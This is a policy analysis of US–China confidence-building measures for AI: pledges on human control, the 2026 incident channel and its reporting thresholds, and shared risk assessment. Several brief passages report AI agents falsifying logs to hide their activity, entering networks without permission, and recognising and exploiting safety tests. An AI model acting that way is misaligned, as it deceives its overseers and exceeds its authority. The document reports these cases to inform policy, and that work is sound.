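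After the collision, Washington would want to know whether a Chinese officer or the vessel's software had made the turn. Horowitz and Scharre hoped to reduce this ambiguity. But CNAS lists "remote control or autonomous?" among the things a rival cannot readily verify, along with a vessel's programmed emergency orders. Position, speed, lights and radio broadcasts are much easier to check. A rule that every vessel must keep clear therefore works better than a promise about who is in control, because the American side can see whether the Chinese vessel complied without knowing what steered it.

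A hotline call might not settle the matter either. If Beijing blamed a software fault, it would have to explain the fault convincingly and show that it would not happen again. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that a government could do this with current AI models, which fail unpredictably and are hard to explain simply. They conclude that states should agree on how to communicate about such failures before deploying autonomous weapons. The two governments would probably also disagree about who was trespassing, and none of the proposals resolves the territorial claim.

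The proposals are weaker still if a collision is deliberate. CNAS notes that a navy may provoke an uncrewed vessel to see how its software or remote operators react. A commander may also see damaging one as a fairly safe way to send a warning, because nobody dies. CNAS therefore expects that one or both governments might set the rules aside in a serious crisis. In March 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea after interfering with it, and the drone crashed. CNAS does not think confidence-building measures would have prevented the collision.

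### Objections and replies

Verification has worked best on things that inspectors can measure. Under the 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable instrument can show whether an AI model will behave dangerously. Researchers are studying what happens inside these models, but their methods do not yet produce results that all experts would accept.

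In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) argues that exchanging information can be useful even without verification. She distinguishes measures that concern capabilities, such as data exchanges backed by inspection, from those that concern behaviour, such as hotlines and regular talks. Capabilities are harder to assess when they depend on software, but governments can still talk to each other. OSCE states set a precedent in cyber security by adopting 16 voluntary measures between 2013 and 2016, including exchanges of doctrine and reports of vulnerabilities.

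This reply is convincing for hotlines and rules at sea, but less so for system cards and incident reports, which depend on honest self-reporting. Self-reporting has worked poorly under the Biological Weapons Convention. Its members are supposed to submit forms about their biological activities, but Puscas finds that they have done so rarely and inconsistently. Some lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the bigger problem. States have also submitted wrong information by mistake, because they were short of time or their agencies had not coordinated, and such errors can create the suspicion that the forms are meant to remove.

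Companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons, so diplomats may not know what laboratories in their own country can do. Shoker and colleagues respond that laboratories can carry out many of the measures themselves. Something similar has happened in space, where official talks stalled and commercial operators began to define good practice to protect their investments. But a company cannot promise how a navy will behave. Crews also cannot always tell whose vessel they have met, since the US Navy has used uncrewed vessels that a contractor, Saildrone, operates in the Persian Gulf.

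At the UNIDIR workshop, some participants worried that states have no agreed definition of AI. Others replied that states had developed confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. In 2013, OSCE members dealt with a lack of shared cyber definitions by agreeing to exchange lists of their national terms and to work towards a common glossary later. Two governments can open a hotline without defining AI, but a duty to report incidents needs a shared definition, because each government would otherwise decide for itself what it had to report. The OpenAI–Berkeley participants left that question open.

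The most serious objection is that disclosure may help a rival. Shoker and colleagues reply that safety research is partly separate from performance research. A laboratory can publish a test for dangerous answers without explaining how to build a stronger model, which is one reason companies already share such tests. Miotto adds that a state may want others to see some of its strengths. It could demonstrate that an armoured vehicle steers itself well while keeping the algorithm and training data secret. These replies work for information about strengths or shared dangers. They help less with a flaw in a weapon already in service, which an adversary would most like to know about and an honest incident report might reveal.

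Weaker states may also fear that openness will hurt them more than it hurts the leaders. Workshop participants suggested rewarding cooperative states with access to shared data and testing facilities, but admitted that this would mean little to the United States or China, which have plenty of data. According to CNAS, China tends to believe that verification favours the stronger side and expects trust to come first, while Western governments usually see confidence-building measures as a way to create trust. China also prefers multilateral to bilateral verification. A UN forum would suit this preference, but a new UN expert group was the least popular idea among the delegates Puscas surveyed.

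## Pledges on military AI and human control

While researchers were drafting detailed measures, governments endorsed general pledges about how their armed forces would use AI. These pledges are not legally binding and give no state the right to check on another. Some have dozens of endorsers. The United States and China made one with each other in Lima in 2024 and, by one official's account, another in Shenzhen in 2026.

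### From The Hague to A Coruña

The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it pledge to keep their military AI within international law, have senior officials oversee the most dangerous uses, train operators and test each system throughout its life. They should also be able to shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly. Each state's own defence personnel should be able to audit how a system was built, but other governments learn nothing from these audits.

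China did not endorse the declaration. In October 2023 it published its own initiative on AI governance, which *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) describes as a response to the American declaration. The declaration's endorsers held their first meeting in Washington in March 2024.

The Netherlands and South Korea organised a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in the same month as the American declaration. The first summit's call to action asked governments to develop national strategies for military AI and to keep people responsible for its use. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific Blueprint for Action, which called for human control over every step critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Romansky counts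 over 60 endorsing states.

Support fell by almost half at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed its 20 principles, which included clear chains of command, thorough testing and sharing some information about national oversight.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A further resolution a year later provided for informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. Neither resolution requires armed forces to change what they do.

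| Text | States in support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late November 2024 | Led it | No | No |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Over 60 | Yes | No | No |
| First UN resolution, December 2024 | 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions | Yes | Yes | Voted against |
| REAIM principles, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | No | No | No |

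China supported the two mildest texts and stayed out of those with more specific duties. The United States supported all four earlier texts under President Joe Biden but declined to endorse the A Coruña principles under President Donald Trump. According to Romansky, some governments are reluctant because they do not want to restrict themselves while a rival remains free, and others will accept only the weakest terms that all can agree on, to keep whatever advantage they think they have. She finds a "chasm" between the principles that states endorse and the standards engineers and officers would need to apply them.

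The Netherlands and South Korea have been the most active of the chip-supplying states. They founded REAIM, proposed the UN resolution and endorsed every text in the table. Japan endorsed the Political Declaration. Taiwan has no vote in the General Assembly, but its absence matters less here than it would in an agreement to limit compute, because these texts concern how armed forces behave rather than what hardware they own. For the same reason, Dutch and South Korean support cannot make up for the absence of the United States and China, whose armed forces the pledges would most need to cover.

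### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House statement, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary also included the point about nuclear weapons, so both governments put the pledge in writing, though in separate summaries.

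The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. It came while official talks on nuclear arms were stalled. The first formal talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, had apparently not covered nuclear decisions.

The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI system classifies radar signals as incoming missiles and recommends retaliation. If a president then has ten minutes to decide and follows the recommendation, the government has still kept its pledge because a human made the decision. The Seoul blueprint also covers the steps that inform a decision. The first version of the Political Declaration had a similar line on nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it in the November 2023 revision.

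Later accounts overstate the scope of what was agreed in Lima. The Los Angeles Times wrote in May 2026 that both sides had agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Romansky describes an agreement on human control over nuclear "command, control and communications". Those terms would cover warning systems and the networks that carry orders, neither of which appears in the sentence the White House published.

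### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during that year's Asia-Pacific summit. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made by "SI", or super intelligence, the administration's term for AI. He called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

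NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* places Bessent beside Trump at the start of the talks, so he was in a position to know. But his is the only account from either government that attributes an agreement on military AI to the meeting.

| Record | What it contains on AI | Military use? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese account of the talks, 19 November | Xi calls for both countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control; Trump favours cooperation on super intelligence | No |
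| Declaration by China, Russia and the United States, 19 November | Nothing | No |
| Trump to NBC, 19 November | Some minimum limits would be good | Not in the reported remarks |
| Trump at the White House, 20 November | "Joint guardrails", without details | Not in the reported remarks |
| Bessent on CNBC, 20 November | Humans must be involved in military decisions | Yes |

The Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) from the state news agency Xinhua, includes the sentence on human control in Xi's own remarks. A later paragraph covers what the two sides agreed, an action plan for a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", and does not mention AI. Xi had also called for human control of AI at the White House in September, as *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026) reported at the time. His sentence in Shenzhen may therefore reflect a standing Chinese position rather than a new agreement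 with Trump.

None of this contradicts Bessent. Leaders often discuss more than their governments publish, and an agreement on military AI would fit within Xi's general statement. However, Beijing has not publicly endorsed anything as specific as Bessent's version. The three-power declaration promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, so it would have been a natural place for at least the Lima pledge. But none of the four points in the full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concerns AI.

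The White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), after Xi's state visit in September. After the Shenzhen talks, NDTV reported that Washington had not yet published its own account of them, and no White House text appears to have followed by early December. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the White House did not answer questions about the agreement from the Epoch Times, an American newspaper critical of the Chinese government.

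Trump's own remarks were about limits on AI in general. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he announced the guardrails in the middle of a press conference, without saying what they would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that when NBC asked him what minimum limits he and Xi had in mind, he replied that they had not discussed definitions.

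The attendance list also suggests that the presidents did not work out military details. 何 lists the American secretaries of state, commerce and the Treasury, and the Chinese foreign and finance ministers, but neither country's defence minister. The list may be incomplete, and both presidents have authority over their armed forces. But the officials who would have to turn such an understanding into orders seem to have been absent.

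### What would count as human involvement?

Bessent described the understanding in three ways during the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These versions would have different effects. If a general approved a three-day air campaign and an AI system then chose each target and when to strike it, the general's approval would satisfy a rule about launching major operations. A rule about "any military decisions" would require a person to take part in every strike. A rule forbidding autonomy in "major military actions" might or might not allow the AI system's role, depending on whether the action is the whole campaign or each strike.

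A warship's defences might fire automatically at an incoming missile because a human would be too slow. A rule covering every decision would forbid this, and it is hard to believe that either navy would accept one. The two versions limited to "major" actions would probably allow automatic firing, but neither government has said which actions count as major.

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the same question of whether a commander must confirm each strike or only the operation. It also distinguishes recognising a military target from deciding to destroy it. Armies already use AI to pick out objects in drone footage, so a person who approves a strike may be relying on a machine's identification of the target.

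The two governments would also need to specify how much a person must do in each decision. An officer who presses "approve" every few seconds is involved in every decision but has no time to question any of them. Even a thoughtful officer may defer to the machine, as the commander of the USS Sides did when the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

### Does an unverifiable pledge build confidence?

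Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, makes the diplomatic case for the Lima statement. He told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a breaking of the seal" because it proved that the two governments could agree on something about AI. That was an achievement after the Geneva talks, where the Chinese delegation had treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan thinks Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The Lima statement was easier to accept because it was short and limited no capability.

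But Sullivan's own account weakens the claim that such pledges lead to further talks. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem very interested. The Los Angeles Times attributes the revival of interest in spring 2026 to both governments' alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. The Lima pledge seems unlikely to have caused the later talks, although it may have made them easier to propose.

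Shoker and colleagues argue more broadly for non-binding measures, which states can join even when they have little trust in each other, and which the United States can join without asking Congress. Agreed rules also give governments the language to name and shame a state that breaks them, and a state that keeps its commitments during a crisis reassures others. They cite Russia, which invaded Ukraine but continued to share information about missile launches with the United States.

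Other states can't verify a pledge on human control the way they can verify the launch announcements in the Russian example. If Russia announces a launch, American satellites and radar can confirm that it took place as announced, and they would also detect an unannounced launch. But nobody outside a command post can see whether an officer considered a strike or a computer ordered it. CNAS found the same problem with uncrewed vessels. Shoker and colleagues concede more generally that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of what its owner intends.

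They also note that autonomy is a spectrum without an agreed definition, and suggest that rivals discuss the definition and exchange military doctrine early in confidence-building. Applied to Shenzhen, this would mean each government describing which operations need a person's approval, at what rank and at what stage. The other side could not check that officers followed the procedure, but it would know the procedure and could ask about it after an incident.

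TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* objects that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. There is also no published rule, which even the self-checking that Fujimoto and Benz criticise would need.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, argues that Washington should have "clear-eyed expectations" of AI diplomacy with China and keep its own interests in mind. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington came to regret earlier agreements with Beijing, including one on cyber security under President Barack Obama, because it believed they had put American companies at a disadvantage. A military pledge could create a similar disadvantage if it slowed one side's weapons development while the other side ignored it.

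How serious this danger is depends on what the pledge covers. Leaders have their own strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, so the Lima pledge is believable even without inspection. For the same reason, it requires little of either side and probably changes little. A rule requiring human involvement in every strike would change a great deal, and each side would have more reason to suspect the other of cheating. The United States is also investing heavily in autonomous weapons. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

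Bessent insists that the United States must win the race for better AI, and he sees no conflict between that race and the understanding. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of international trade quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), interprets the American position less favourably. He thinks Washington wants to keep its technological lead while the two countries manage risks together. On that view, China has little reason to accept a strict rule on military AI without something in return.

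Shenzhen is so far a weaker confidence-building measure than Lima, even though Bessent's version of it covers far more than nuclear weapons. Beijing's own summary of the Lima meeting contains a promise that Washington could cite if China gave a machine control over a nuclear launch. If China let a machine run an air campaign, Washington could cite only an American official's television interview. The Shenzhen understanding may even cause confusion if American officials expect restraint that Chinese commanders have never heard of.

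Either government could improve on this alone. In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 that aim to preserve human accountability and judgement in military uses of AI. Congress has not passed them, but a law would give Beijing a public text to read. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and their officials still have to write the action plan on strategic stability. If both governments' summaries of that meeting included a matching sentence on military AI, it would show that China shares Bessent's understanding of what the presidents agreed.

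## The US–China incident channel and dialogue of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create an incident channel, a standing line for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Both governments published these agreements in nearly identical words, which makes them firmer than the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. Neither government appears to have said publicly what counts as an incident or which office will receive the notifications.

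### From Geneva to Washington

The idea of an emergency line for AI goes back to 2023, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about it, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the two governments arranged talks in Geneva for May 2024. Four attendees told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but soon lost them, when the Chinese side showed little interest in runaway AI and raised export controls instead. The newspaper names only one participant, Daniel Remler, then at the State Department, so the Chinese account is missing.

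Jake Sullivan and Remler explain the Chinese attitude differently. Sullivan thinks China was concentrating on practical uses of AI, so warnings about extremely capable systems seemed irrelevant to it. Remler doubts this, saying that Chinese engineers follow American work closely and that China has fallen behind for lack of computing power, not by choice. If Sullivan is right, real accidents with AI systems should have made Beijing more interested in a channel. If Remler is right, Beijing understood the danger in 2024 but still preferred to talk about chips, and could do so again.

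The talks lapsed after Trump took office in January 2025. They revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel but had not decided how formal it should be. Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said at about the same time that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. An emergency line was easier to accept because it did not involve governing AI.

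At the Beijing summit, Trump and Xi mainly set up trade bodies, chartering a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Ng (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026) attributes an agreement to improve communication on AI risks to both the May and September summits. The specific terms date from September.

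Bessent negotiated the dialogue and incident channel with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump and Xi endorsed the channel in Washington a few days later.

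In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, the Chinese blogger Wang Zhiyuan (2026) suggests another cause. Two days before the New York talks, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship that spring because of a false report from an AI chatbot. Wang infers the connection from the dates and concedes that neither government has linked the incident to the talks. The near miss may have added urgency, but the White House was already exploring a channel in May, four months before CNN's report.

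### The September texts compared

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own list of results the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
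| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that officials must have worked from a common draft. The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", yet the Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout. The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so for now the two texts cover the same events. The difference would matter only if someone later argued that "SI incidents" meant accidents with exceptionally powerful systems.

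Both texts say the governments have agreed to establish the channel, so it was still a plan in September. They set no opening date and do not oblige either side to send or answer warnings. They also lack the 1963 hotline memorandum's requirement that both sides keep the line working.

American officials also wanted to limit what the dialogue could become. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. This position would allow warnings and exchanges of views but exclude a common regulator.

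### Who runs the talks, and have they met again?

The two countries held at least one session of the dialogue before their leaders announced it. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that they had just held their first dialogue on AI, during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Securities Times' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). He presumably meant the first under the trade mechanism, since the Geneva talks took place two years earlier. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the discussion as part of the economic and trade talks.

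The evidence for a second session is weaker. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. But *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News, reports that the two governments had set a separate session for 27 November and that their teams had worked on the agenda and participant list online and in person. It is unclear whether that session took place. If it did not, the two governments met the November deadline in both texts only if the presidents' own conversation counts.

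United Daily News names He Lifeng and Bessent as joint chairs of the September session. Both are senior economic officials who usually negotiate tariffs and purchases with each other. This may have helped start the dialogue, because they already met regularly and had a trade truce to protect. It also means that a breakdown in trade talks could disrupt the dialogue.

The officials who chair a dialogue do not necessarily run an emergency channel, which needs someone on duty at night. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that Bessent took the lead on creating the channel. Wang wrote in late September that no Chinese agency had clearly taken it on. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found nothing in public statements about who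 would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Officials may have settled more in private, although they could easily have announced a contact point.

### The reported "minimum guardrails"

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. If the report is accurate, the agreement would go well beyond a channel for reporting accidents, because guardrails suggest limits on how companies build or use AI.

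The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not support the report. It includes Xi's general call for safety and human control but does not mention guardrails. The White House had not published its own account.

The phrase seems to come from Trump's vague remarks to NBC that day about minimum limits. At the White House on 20 November, he said "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ. So Trump has claimed an agreement to write rules later, which Beijing has not confirmed.

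Trump's other statements make it harder to guess what he has in mind. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also spoke against global rules for AI on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. A private arrangement between the two countries would be compatible with that opposition, but it would be a clear change from his position in September.

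### What a usable channel needs

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, that both governments would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. A government cannot warn a rival about an accident that a company has kept to itself. An AI company has reasons to delay reporting, including the risk to its reputation, possible lawsuits and the days it may need to work out what its system did.

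The two governments then need a notification threshold, the agreed level of seriousness at which an incident must be reported. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, accessing websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. In September, the United States proposed notification for threats to national security. The table applies these three thresholds to invented incidents.

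| Invented incident | Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) | National security threat (US proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's agent enters a Chinese retailer's server and copies files | Report | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| The agent enters a Chinese power company's network but breaks nothing | Report | Probably no report | Depends on who judges |
| The agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Report | Report | Depends on who judges |
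| In a laboratory test, a new model hides its actions but never gets out | No report | No report | Depends on who judges |

The power company is the case most likely to cause a crisis, because Chinese engineers who found an intruder there would suspect preparation for an attack. A threshold based on harm would not cover this case, while Triolo's would cover it along with many trivial ones. Wang cites a British research group, CLTR, which recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Most would presumably not concern the other country, but officials who received several minor alerts a week might stop reading them carefully. The governments could combine the two thresholds by requiring reports of any unauthorised entry into a short list of critical systems, and of serious harm anywhere else.

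A national security threshold is the most flexible and the easiest to dispute. Wang says the main disagreement is over who decides that a threat is serious, and that China does not want one side to set the definition alone. He does not say how he knows the Chinese position, but the concern is reasonable. A sender with sole control of the definition can keep quiet about anything embarrassing, and a recipient with that control can demand an explanation of every suspicious event.

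Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better, since a government that ordered an attack will not announce it. It could still be useful when criminals or a third country use an American or Chinese model in an attack, because the developer's government could pass on what the company knows.

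Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Diplomats can say that an intrusion was accidental, but the other side will want reasons to believe it. Christopher LaRoche writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. The Straits Times quotes him in its preview of the Shenzhen meeting, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

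Suppose an American agent has entered the Chinese power company's network. A useful alert would give the internet addresses it came from, the time it started, the systems it reached and whether the AI company had stopped it. Chinese engineers could check most of this against their own records and remove the intruder. But the agent's records may be unreliable. In one of the summer's incidents, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Technical staff would therefore need independent records from the network as well as the AI company's account.

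Such an alert also reveals secrets, and Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how the two sides protect them. China would learn how an American model breaks into networks, and by replying it would tell Washington which defences had failed. This is a milder form of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections. The two sides could reduce it by agreeing in advance on a short form that describes effects but not methods, and by promising not to use the contents for espionage. Neither could check that the other kept the promise, so officials would probably send as little as they could.

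Sisson wants a quick route to the leaders for the most serious cases, such as an incident affecting nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. Bessent and He could each reach their president, but neither commands any forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. An AI agent that disabled a radar station would fall under both arrangements. Unless officials decide beforehand which line to use, the two governments could lose time or receive different explanations from different offices.

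The channel also excludes every country except the United States and China. Australia's government said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals, but the September texts would not require the United States to warn Australia of such an incident. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, do not need the consent of chip-supplying states for the channel because it does not involve hardware.

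### Leverage, silence and false explanations

Sceptics fear that Beijing will use the talks to gain concessions. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which China claims to be behind and gets easier terms. It counts China's entry into the World Trade Organization among the agreements that Washington regrets. Chinese state-backed media, meanwhile, called recent American warnings about AI a "fearmongering" tactic to give the United States an advantage, according to ChinaTechNews.

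An incident channel offers less to bargain over than those earlier agreements because it limits nobody's technology. But either side could still threaten to suspend the dialogue to win a concession on something else, most obviously chip controls, given what happened in Geneva. The Americans tried to keep chip controls separate from the dialogue this time. Wang reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said export controls on chips were not on the agenda.

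Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi met three days later anyway, and Xi still asked for more coordination on AI safety. Export controls had dominated the discussion in Geneva, so this is some evidence that Beijing now wants the talks for their own sake.

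It is limited evidence, though, because Xi had other reasons to keep the meeting. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing needed to stop further export controls and saw Trump as its best hope of doing so (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it lapses, the AI dialogue may also lose the forum that hosts it.

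A harder objection is that China may not answer in a crisis, just as it left American calls unanswered in 2001 and 2023. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, but China's record gives little reason to count on a reply.

The channel is most valuable for sending warnings, which do not require a discussion. A government whose AI system has entered a foreign power grid has a strong interest in explaining itself before the other side retaliates. It can send a written warning with technical details, and the recipient can act on them without replying. Russian and American notices of missile launches also work this way. For this purpose, an inbox monitored by engineers would be better than a telephone on a minister's desk.

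A government could also misuse such warnings by claiming, after a deliberate intrusion, that an AI agent had acted on its own. An official channel might make that excuse sound more respectable. The recipient would have to judge from the details. A prompt warning that lets it stop the intrusion deserves much more trust than an explanation offered only after discovery, because an attacker who gave that warning would lose its access.

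These difficulties help explain why specialists expect little at first. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. McGuire still thinks the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would begin by discussing how each country sees the dangers and what it can do at home to reduce them.

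That conversation could expose disagreements about the threshold before an accident does, though it would not produce a working channel by itself. Each government could also act without waiting for the other, by requiring its own companies to report serious incidents and by publishing the name of an office that receives warnings.

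## Joint assessments and shared testing of AI systems

The United States and China would find it easier to agree on which AI incidents to report if they had the same up-to-date picture of what AI systems can do and what has already gone wrong. Policy writers call this shared situational awareness. Governments have tried to build it through a scientific report, a network of testing institutes and two UN bodies. China takes part in the report and the UN bodies but not in the network, the only one of these that tests models. The United States belongs to the network but has withheld its support from the report and opposed the UN panel.

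### Who assesses the risks

The International AI Safety Report began at Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the independent researchers who write it. About 30 states, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate an expert to the panel that advises the researchers. China has nominated experts. The United States nominated one for the first full edition in January 2025, then declined to back the second in February 2026.

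The researchers review published studies and run no tests of their own, so taking part gives a state no access to unreleased models. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, according to *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, a news digest from Briefly. The digest quotes a warning that reliable testing before release "has become harder to conduct", partly because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. The 2025 edition divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, uses these categories for its crisis scenarios.

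The network of AI institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government, it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. The members run joint tests and have agreed on a guide to good practice in evaluation, which Britain's AI Security Institute has published (UK AISI, 2026). Each institute makes its own arrangements with AI companies, so membership does not by itself give access to the companies' newest models.

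In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than two. Its main task is to summarize the evidence each year. The Dialogue is open to all UN members, and the Assembly scheduled its first sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

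| | Safety Report | Institutes' network | UN panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Independent experts; advisers from about 30 states and three organisations | Nine states and the EU | 40 experts | All UN members |
| Output | Regular reviews of research | Joint tests and guidance | Yearly summary | Discussion |
| Access to frontier models | None of its own | Depends on each institute | No right of access | None |
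| China | Nominates an expert | Not a member | Two experts | Can take part |
| United States | Withheld support in 2026 | Member | Two experts, but voted against the appointments | Can take part |

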